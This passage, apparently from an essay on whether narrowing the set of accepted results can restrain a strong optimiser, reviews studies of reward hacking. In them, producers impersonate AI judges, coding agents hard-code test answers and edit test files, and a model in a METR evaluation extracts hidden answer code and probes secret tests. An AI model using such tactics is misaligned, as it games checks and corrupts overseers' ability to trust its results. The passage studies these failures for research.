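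The worry applies to the experiments that follow, which all use systems far weaker than the ones the two men had in mind. But those experiments can at least show what happens when a machine learns to satisfy a judge that makes mistakes.

### Training against a stronger judge

Christiano prefers a judge somewhat stronger than the producer, which is the easier case to test. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, with other models as judges. In 11 of 12 pairings, the judge was between 1 and 16 times the producer's size, measured in parameters. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and the producer earned more reward the more strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

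These are some of the results for the smaller producer, which has half a billion parameters, on 200 problems it had not trained on. Each cell gives the figure before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
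| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Average accuracy never rose more than four percentage points above its starting level in any of the 12 pairings. When Wang rewarded the smaller producer for correct answers instead, its accuracy didn't detectably improve either, so its lack of progress under the judges isn't evidence against them. But rewarding correct answers didn't make its accuracy collapse, as the weakest judge did. The larger producer gained about five points with the same reward.

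The best judge in the table initially accepted 16% of the smaller producer's wrong answers, but late in training it accepted 47%, because the producer had learned to make the kinds of mistakes the judge missed. A false positive rate measured before training can therefore greatly underestimate the rate later on. Even the initial rate is far above the one in 100 million that would make a search through a million independent candidates reasonably safe.

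One of the mistakes that the judge with 7 billion parameters accepted was a simple addition error. Three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the larger producer gave the total as 31 instead of 41, after getting every earlier step right.

These results count against the idea that a modest advantage in size is enough, but only weakly against Christiano. He wanted the judge to use its advantage to think longer and inspect the producer's work, whereas Wang's judges gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first. Within each family of models, the larger judges were also harder to fool, as Christiano would have expected.

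### Training against a weaker judge

A weaker judge should have more trouble. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied one at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's ratings serve as another's reward. The producer was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no further training. The judge could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems itself. The producer initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge.

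The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the producer's reward was the share of votes in its favour. Without other help, the judge lost its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The producer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from its peak. The producer had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or another participant, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. This is a modest version of the object Yudkowsky imagined, which the judge accepts because of the object's effect on the judge rather than because it is a burrito.

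The researchers then added a critic. The same model learned both to produce solutions and to argue that they were wrong, and the critic earned 1 − r whenever the producer earned r. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. The difference in peaks is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because people without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

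This supports Christiano's hope that some strategy could let a judge win even when it is weaker than the producer. In early trials, however, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The researchers had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words, which also left it less room to explain subtle mistakes. When they weakened the judge further by removing its private reasoning and shortening its replies, the producer exploited the judge sooner, though letting the producer answer the critic partly made up for this.

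In Kenton and colleagues' study, the judge could not see the producer's private reasoning, so the study did not test Christiano's proposal to inspect the computation. The task also had definite answers, and the researchers warn that without such answers a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

A critic is useful only if it notices something the judge would have missed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles. They did not train the models against the judge. The stronger model proposed an answer, and in some trials it also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. They scored the judge on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones.

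Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. In one of the three, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, compared with 62.5% for the producer, so a judge much worse at the task than the producer can still benefit from a critic. In the two pairings with no clear difference, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked them less often once it had the critic's opinion to rely on. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense.

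It also suggests that a critic could address only some of Yudkowsky's worries. If the producer knows that a burrito contains poison, a critic with the same knowledge has a reason to reveal it, and the judge can then test for it. But the critic can't report a poison that neither of them has heard of, so the judge will accept the burrito as it would have without a critic.

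## What learned systems show

A search can find strange members of an accepted set without modern machine learning. Eurisko, the program that used warships as fuel tenders, did so in 1981. Lenat explains in his 1983 paper *EURISKO* that each player of the wargame had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet. The accepted set contained every fleet that obeyed more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko threw out illegal fleets, simulated battles between the rest, and selected for winning. Each ship had about 50 parameters, with about ten values for each, so there were some 10⁵⁰ possible ships and even more possible fleets.

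The game's designers had calculated that about 20 enormous ships would be best, and most players brought similar fleets. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, just below the limit of 100, and most were slow, heavily armoured and covered in small missile weapons. In a typical first exchange, the enemy sank about 15 of them and lost 5 of its own 20, so the enemy was bound to run out of ships first. Eurisko also exploited the casualty rule, under which a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. It designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

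Unlike the cheapest ten-feature strawberry, these ships usually had values just short of the end of each range. Eurisko derived from its simulations the general rule that the best design is nearly always close to an extreme but not quite there. Most of the ships, for example, had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum. A safeguard that flagged only the most extreme values would have missed these ships.

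The organisers then tightened the rules. One of Eurisko's ships was so small and agile that normal ships couldn't hit it, so it could hold the front line while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs. A ban on repairs made that ship almost useless. Lenat ran the program again under the new rules, and its fleet of very fast, unarmoured ships won the 1982 tournament. Like the patches in the heroin story, the new boundary excluded the old designs but left many others. A conservative boundary, admitting only fleets like those people had already used, would have excluded both winners.

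Lenat reviewed Eurisko's work after about every 12 hours of machine time, deleted rules he thought were wrong, and gave himself 60% of the credit for the win. Some later readers suspect he deserved more. A similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981, so people could find such designs too. The search was small by modern standards, at about 10,000 simulated battles according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*.

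### Inputs that fool a recogniser

The organisers wrote their rules by hand, but a machine can also search a set that it has learned. In a comment on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, Christiano described a robot that held a block so that it only looked slotted. The robot was searching among the scenes that its own recogniser accepted as a success. Adding the robot's joint positions helped because it gave the recogniser a new feature, whereas narrowing the set of accepted camera images would not have worked, however strictly it was done.

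Researchers can fool image classifiers in a similar way. They start with any picture, calculate how each pixel affects the classifier's confidence that the picture shows a strawberry, for example, and change each pixel slightly to raise that confidence. After enough repetitions, the confidence may be close to 100% even though people see no strawberry in the picture. The accepted set is every picture the classifier labels a strawberry, and the selection criterion is the classifier's confidence.

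Mind (2017), in *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, connects this to the optimizer's curse and notes that it needs an input with many dimensions. Suppose, for example, that a classifier adds up 10,000 pixels, using weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. If someone changes every pixel by the same small amount in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 100 times the effect of one pixel. If they choose each direction to raise the score, it rises by 10,000 times that effect. A picture can therefore be very unusual for the classifier even if no pixel has changed much. Mind adds that picking the best of many candidates is a cruder version of the same search, since it also favours whatever the scorer overrates.

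Gao and colleagues (2023) optimised a language model's answers against a proxy reward and found that, beyond some point, further optimisation lowered the true reward. They used a larger reward model instead of people to supply the "true" reward, so the experiment measured disagreement between two models. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher is a similar case, despite its limit on divergence.

### Conservative design from old data

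None of these sets was narrow by design. Engineers who design proteins and robots have tested conservatism more directly. They often have measurements of past designs but can't afford to build and test new ones during the search. In offline model-based optimization, they use those measurements to train a model that predicts a design's value, then search for the design with the highest predicted value. According to the review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), the main difficulty is estimating the value of designs unlike those in the data.

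The simplest method is gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes a design x in the direction that most increases its predicted value f̂(x):

x_{k+1} = x_k + η∇f̂(x_k)

Here η sets the size of each step. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, explain why this tends to fail. Working designs may occupy only a thin region of a large space, and any design outside it that f̂ overrates attracts the search. Their remedy is to train the model on its own mistakes:

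1. Start from designs in the data and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model. Many of the resulting designs will be ones that it overrates.
2. Adjust the model to lower its predictions for those designs and raise its predictions for designs in the data, while still fitting the measured values.
3. Repeat these two steps throughout training.
4. Start from the best design in the data and run 50 steps on the finished model.

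In the second step, training minimises

½ × average of (f̂(x) − y)² + α × [average f̂ on the search's designs − average f̂ on the data]

where y is the measured value of a design and α sets how cautious the model is. If α is too small, the model still overrates strange designs. If it is too large, the search never leaves the data. The method doesn't forbid any design, so the boundary is a soft one. It changes the selection criterion to make unfamiliar designs less attractive.

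Trabucco and colleagues tried the method on seven tasks. For each task, they produced 128 designs and measured their real value on the benchmark, repeating this eight times. The table gives the median design's score, averaged over the eight runs, for six of the tasks. Higher is better, but scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative model |
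|---|---|---|---|
| Body of the Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| DNA that binds to a protein | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| DNA that affects protein production | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |

On the three robot tasks, plain gradient ascent made the typical design far worse than one the engineers already had. The conservative model prevented most of this damage on the two robot-body tasks. It helped less with the hopping robot, whose controller has 5,126 adjustable numbers, more than the 3,200 examples in the data. On the superconductor task and the first DNA task, however, plain gradient ascent did better than the conservative model, which rated good but unfamiliar designs too low.

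Other forms of caution also helped with the robots. Training several models and using the lowest of their predictions raised the typical Ant score from 0.134 to 0.185 and the D'Kitty score from 0.509 to 0.746. A method that generates designs resembling the good ones in the data did about as well as the conservative model, with 0.618 on the Ant, 0.887 on the D'Kitty and 0.352 on the hopping robot. These results support staying near known designs in general more than any particular way of doing so.

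Trabucco and colleagues instead mainly score each method by the best of its 128 designs. By this measure, the conservative model beat the best design in the data on every task. Its average normalised score across tasks was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next-best method. This measure suits an engineer who can test all 128 designs and keep the best one. For someone who has to accept whichever design the model produces, the typical design matters more, and the worst one matters most.

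### How far the caution reaches

With plain gradient ascent, the real value of the designs often rose at first and then fell as the optimizer took more steps, though the predicted value kept rising. An engineer without access to the real value couldn't tell when to stop. With the conservative model, the real value stayed high over many more steps, so the choice of stopping point mattered much less.

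Trabucco and colleagues also prove that if α is large enough, the model will not, on average, overestimate the values of the designs that the search finds. The proof makes simplifying assumptions about how neural networks learn and how sharply the true values can change. Because the guarantee concerns only the average, it still allows a dangerous mistake. If the model underrates 99 designs by 1 each and overrates one by 90, its average prediction is still too low, but an optimizer will tend to pick the overrated one. The guarantee also covers only searches with no more steps than the model trained against. A search of 5,000 steps could reach designs that never appeared in training and that the model was never trained to score low.

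Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, ask more generally where a learned model has to be accurate. They review earlier proofs that good average accuracy isn't enough to find a good solution. In one, the unknown function is bowl-shaped and takes values between 0 and 1. A learner can predict it well on average from a modest number of samples, and a standard method could easily find the minimum if it could query the function. But with only a realistic number of samples, no method can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 1/2 above the minimum. The samples reveal the function's value almost everywhere, but not in the small region that determines where the minimum is.

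Qian and colleagues prove that accuracy along the optimizer's own path can be enough. Suppose a search for the bottom of a bowl-shaped function takes T steps in a region of width D, the true slope never exceeds G, and the learned slope is wrong by at most ζ at every point the search visits. The result will then be above the minimum by no more than

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

If D and G are both 1 and ζ is 0.01, this limit is about 0.02 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. A longer search does no harm in this case, because the condition rules out large errors anywhere on the search's path.

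For a permitted category, this would mean that the boundary needs to be accurate only where the search goes. But the learned model, errors included, guides the search, so nobody can check the path in advance by sampling ordinary designs. Qian and colleagues, who can't check it either, build artificial paths from old data, each a chain of nearby designs with rising scores, and train a model to continue them. They say that their theory motivates this method but doesn't prove that it works. The method had the best average rank, 3.1, among 25 methods on five benchmark tasks, but an average rank doesn't show how bad its worst designs are.

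### When a model marks the answers

Some of these benchmark results also depend on a second learned model. Nobody has measured every possible protein, so researchers train a model on existing measurements and use it as an "oracle" to score new designs. If the oracle mistakenly gives a bad design a high score, the benchmark counts that design as a success.

*Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 design methods on a fluorescent protein and a stretch of DNA. The oracle was retrained five times with different random starting points, which should have made little difference. On the protein, three methods came first across the five oracles. Changing the oracle's architecture had a larger effect. The two methods that came first and second under one architecture came tenth and last under another. The conservative model came sixth, eighth or eleventh, depending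 on the architecture.

One method, BootGen, came first on the DNA task every time. Surana and colleagues attribute this to its ability to exploit the oracle, which is unreliable outside its training data. Agreement among several oracles is therefore weak evidence that a design is good, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. The researchers recommend adding checks based on biology and physics, which can reject an impossible sequence even if every oracle scores it highly.

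In the table of conservative designs, the three robot tasks are scored by simulators, and researchers have measured all 65,536 possible sequences for the first DNA task. Neither the large gains on the robot tasks nor the loss on that DNA task is therefore an artefact of a learned oracle. The results may differ because of the size of the design space. A robot controller with thousands of settings leaves a lot of room for strange designs, but a DNA sequence of eight letters leaves little, so caution there does more harm than good.

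### Borrowing a boundary from nature

Recent work on biological design looks for better ways to decide which unfamiliar designs to trust, and one way is to penalise uncertainty. *Predictor-Guided Latent Space Codon Optimization for Maximizing Protein Expression* (2026) deals with DNA sequences that encode the same protein but lead cells to make different amounts of it. The accepted set is exact, because anyone can check which protein a sequence encodes. The method trains a group of models to predict how much protein a sequence will yield and penalises sequences for which their predictions differ.

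For nine antibodies, predictions from the models that guided the search differed very little for the chosen sequences, about as little as for sequences nobody had optimised. Within two other groups of models, not used in the search, predictions for the chosen sequences differed as much as those for sequences from rival methods. The paper considers this normal for outside models and reports that all three groups predicted the highest yields for its sequences. But the comparison shows that the search's apparent caution came partly from the models it used. An optimizer that stays where its own model is confident may still choose solutions for which other models' predictions are uncertain.

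*Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) argues that penalising uncertainty isn't enough. Uncertainty shows where a prediction may be wrong, but not which unfamiliar sequences could work in a living thing, and many couldn't. The paper adds a second model, trained on large collections of natural sequences, that recognises the regularities they share. The boundary is then based on far more examples than the few thousand with measured values, but it marks which sequences resemble natural ones. A sequence inside it can still be deadly, since ricin and botulinum toxin are natural proteins.

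A laboratory test suggests that natural examples can help with ordinary design goals. *Bayesian Optimization of Antibodies Informed by a Generative Model of Evolving Sequences* (2024) started from 1,000 laboratory measurements and designed 200 antibody sequences with a model of how such sequences evolve. A separate predictor rated them significantly easier to manufacture than those of the strongest rival method, which matters because a sequence must be made before it can be tested. Of the designs measured, the most stable was much more stable than every earlier sequence, and the strongest binder beat all but 2 of 997. The test covered only one round of design and measured few sequences, but it relied on real measurements instead of an oracle.

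### Coding agents that pass the tests

Developers can't read every line of code that AI agents write, so the accepted set is often whatever passes an automatic test suite, as it was in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how far this set is from what the developer wanted. Each task has a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. For example, visible tests might check that a program can save a file and that it can rename one, while a hidden test renames a file and then saves it.

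Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what people wanted. That reading is too strong, because an honest programmer can also write features that work separately and fail together. Smaller models had larger gaps, which fits a lack of skill at least as well as it fits gaming the tests. For a whitelist, the cause matters less than the fact that the visible tests accept many programs that don't work.

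This kind of failure happens inside the accepted set, so the natural remedy is to tighten the set. The developer could move the hidden tests into the visible suite, though new gaps might appear in combinations of features that nobody thought to test. Other agents go outside the set, and better tests of the program do little to prevent that.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an environment in which agents could game tests of their code in two ways. An agent could exploit a loophole in the tests by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. It could also edit the test files, changing the boundary that the tests set. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both engaged in explicit reward hacking. Hidden tests did little to improve detection, while a language model that judged the agents' work did very well in unambiguous cases.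 Locking the test files would have prevented the edits but not the hard-coded answers.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) separates the two kinds of behaviour by design. Agents try to raise a model's score on a public test set whose correct answers they can see. The instructions let them send predictions to a fixed evaluator as often as they like but forbid any other use of the answers. An agent may therefore try hundreds of variants and keep the one with the highest public score, even if part of that score is luck. It breaks the rules if it copies the answers, whether or not its predictions look unusual.

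In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take (METR, 2026). METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to discover the contents of the secret tests.

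| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The first and last differ by a factor of more than 20, depending only on whether the evaluators accept the forbidden methods. Excluding the runs that used them doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. If so, the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

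These runs are poor evidence on whether narrowing the category of permitted results would restrain a model. A model that copies the expected answer may return exactly what people asked for, so no narrower definition of a correct answer would exclude it. The runs do support Yudkowsky's view that a machine needs limits on its methods as well as its results. They also show that stating a limit is not enough, since the model broke its instructions. Even a machine that obeys its whitelist can pick a dangerous option from it, and narrowing the whitelist does not help if the machine can edit or ignore it.

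### A strong search inside a narrow boundary

The coding agents search widely, but nobody designed their test suites to admit as little as possible. The conservative design methods try to stay near approved examples, but their searches are weak. Trabucco and colleagues' search takes 50 small steps from a good design, and their model was trained against that same kind of search. No experiment here tests a deliberately conservative boundary against a search far stronger than its builders prepared for.

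Such an experiment would hold the boundary fixed and make the search thousands of times larger, preferably with methods not used in training. People would check the choices made at each size. If the share of bad choices stayed flat, that would support Yudkowsky's hope that a simple idea of conservatism could have no loopholes. If the share rose with the size of the search, as in the earlier illustration, good results from small searches would not show that larger ones are safe.

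The check would also need some equivalent of the poison. In the robot tasks, a bad design walks badly and gets a low score, whereas a poisoned burrito does well on everything the score measures. Even a perfect record would prove little about rare disasters. Trabucco and colleagues measured 1,024 designs for each task. If 1,024 independent choices contained no bad ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 340, and that limit would apply only to the strength of search tested.
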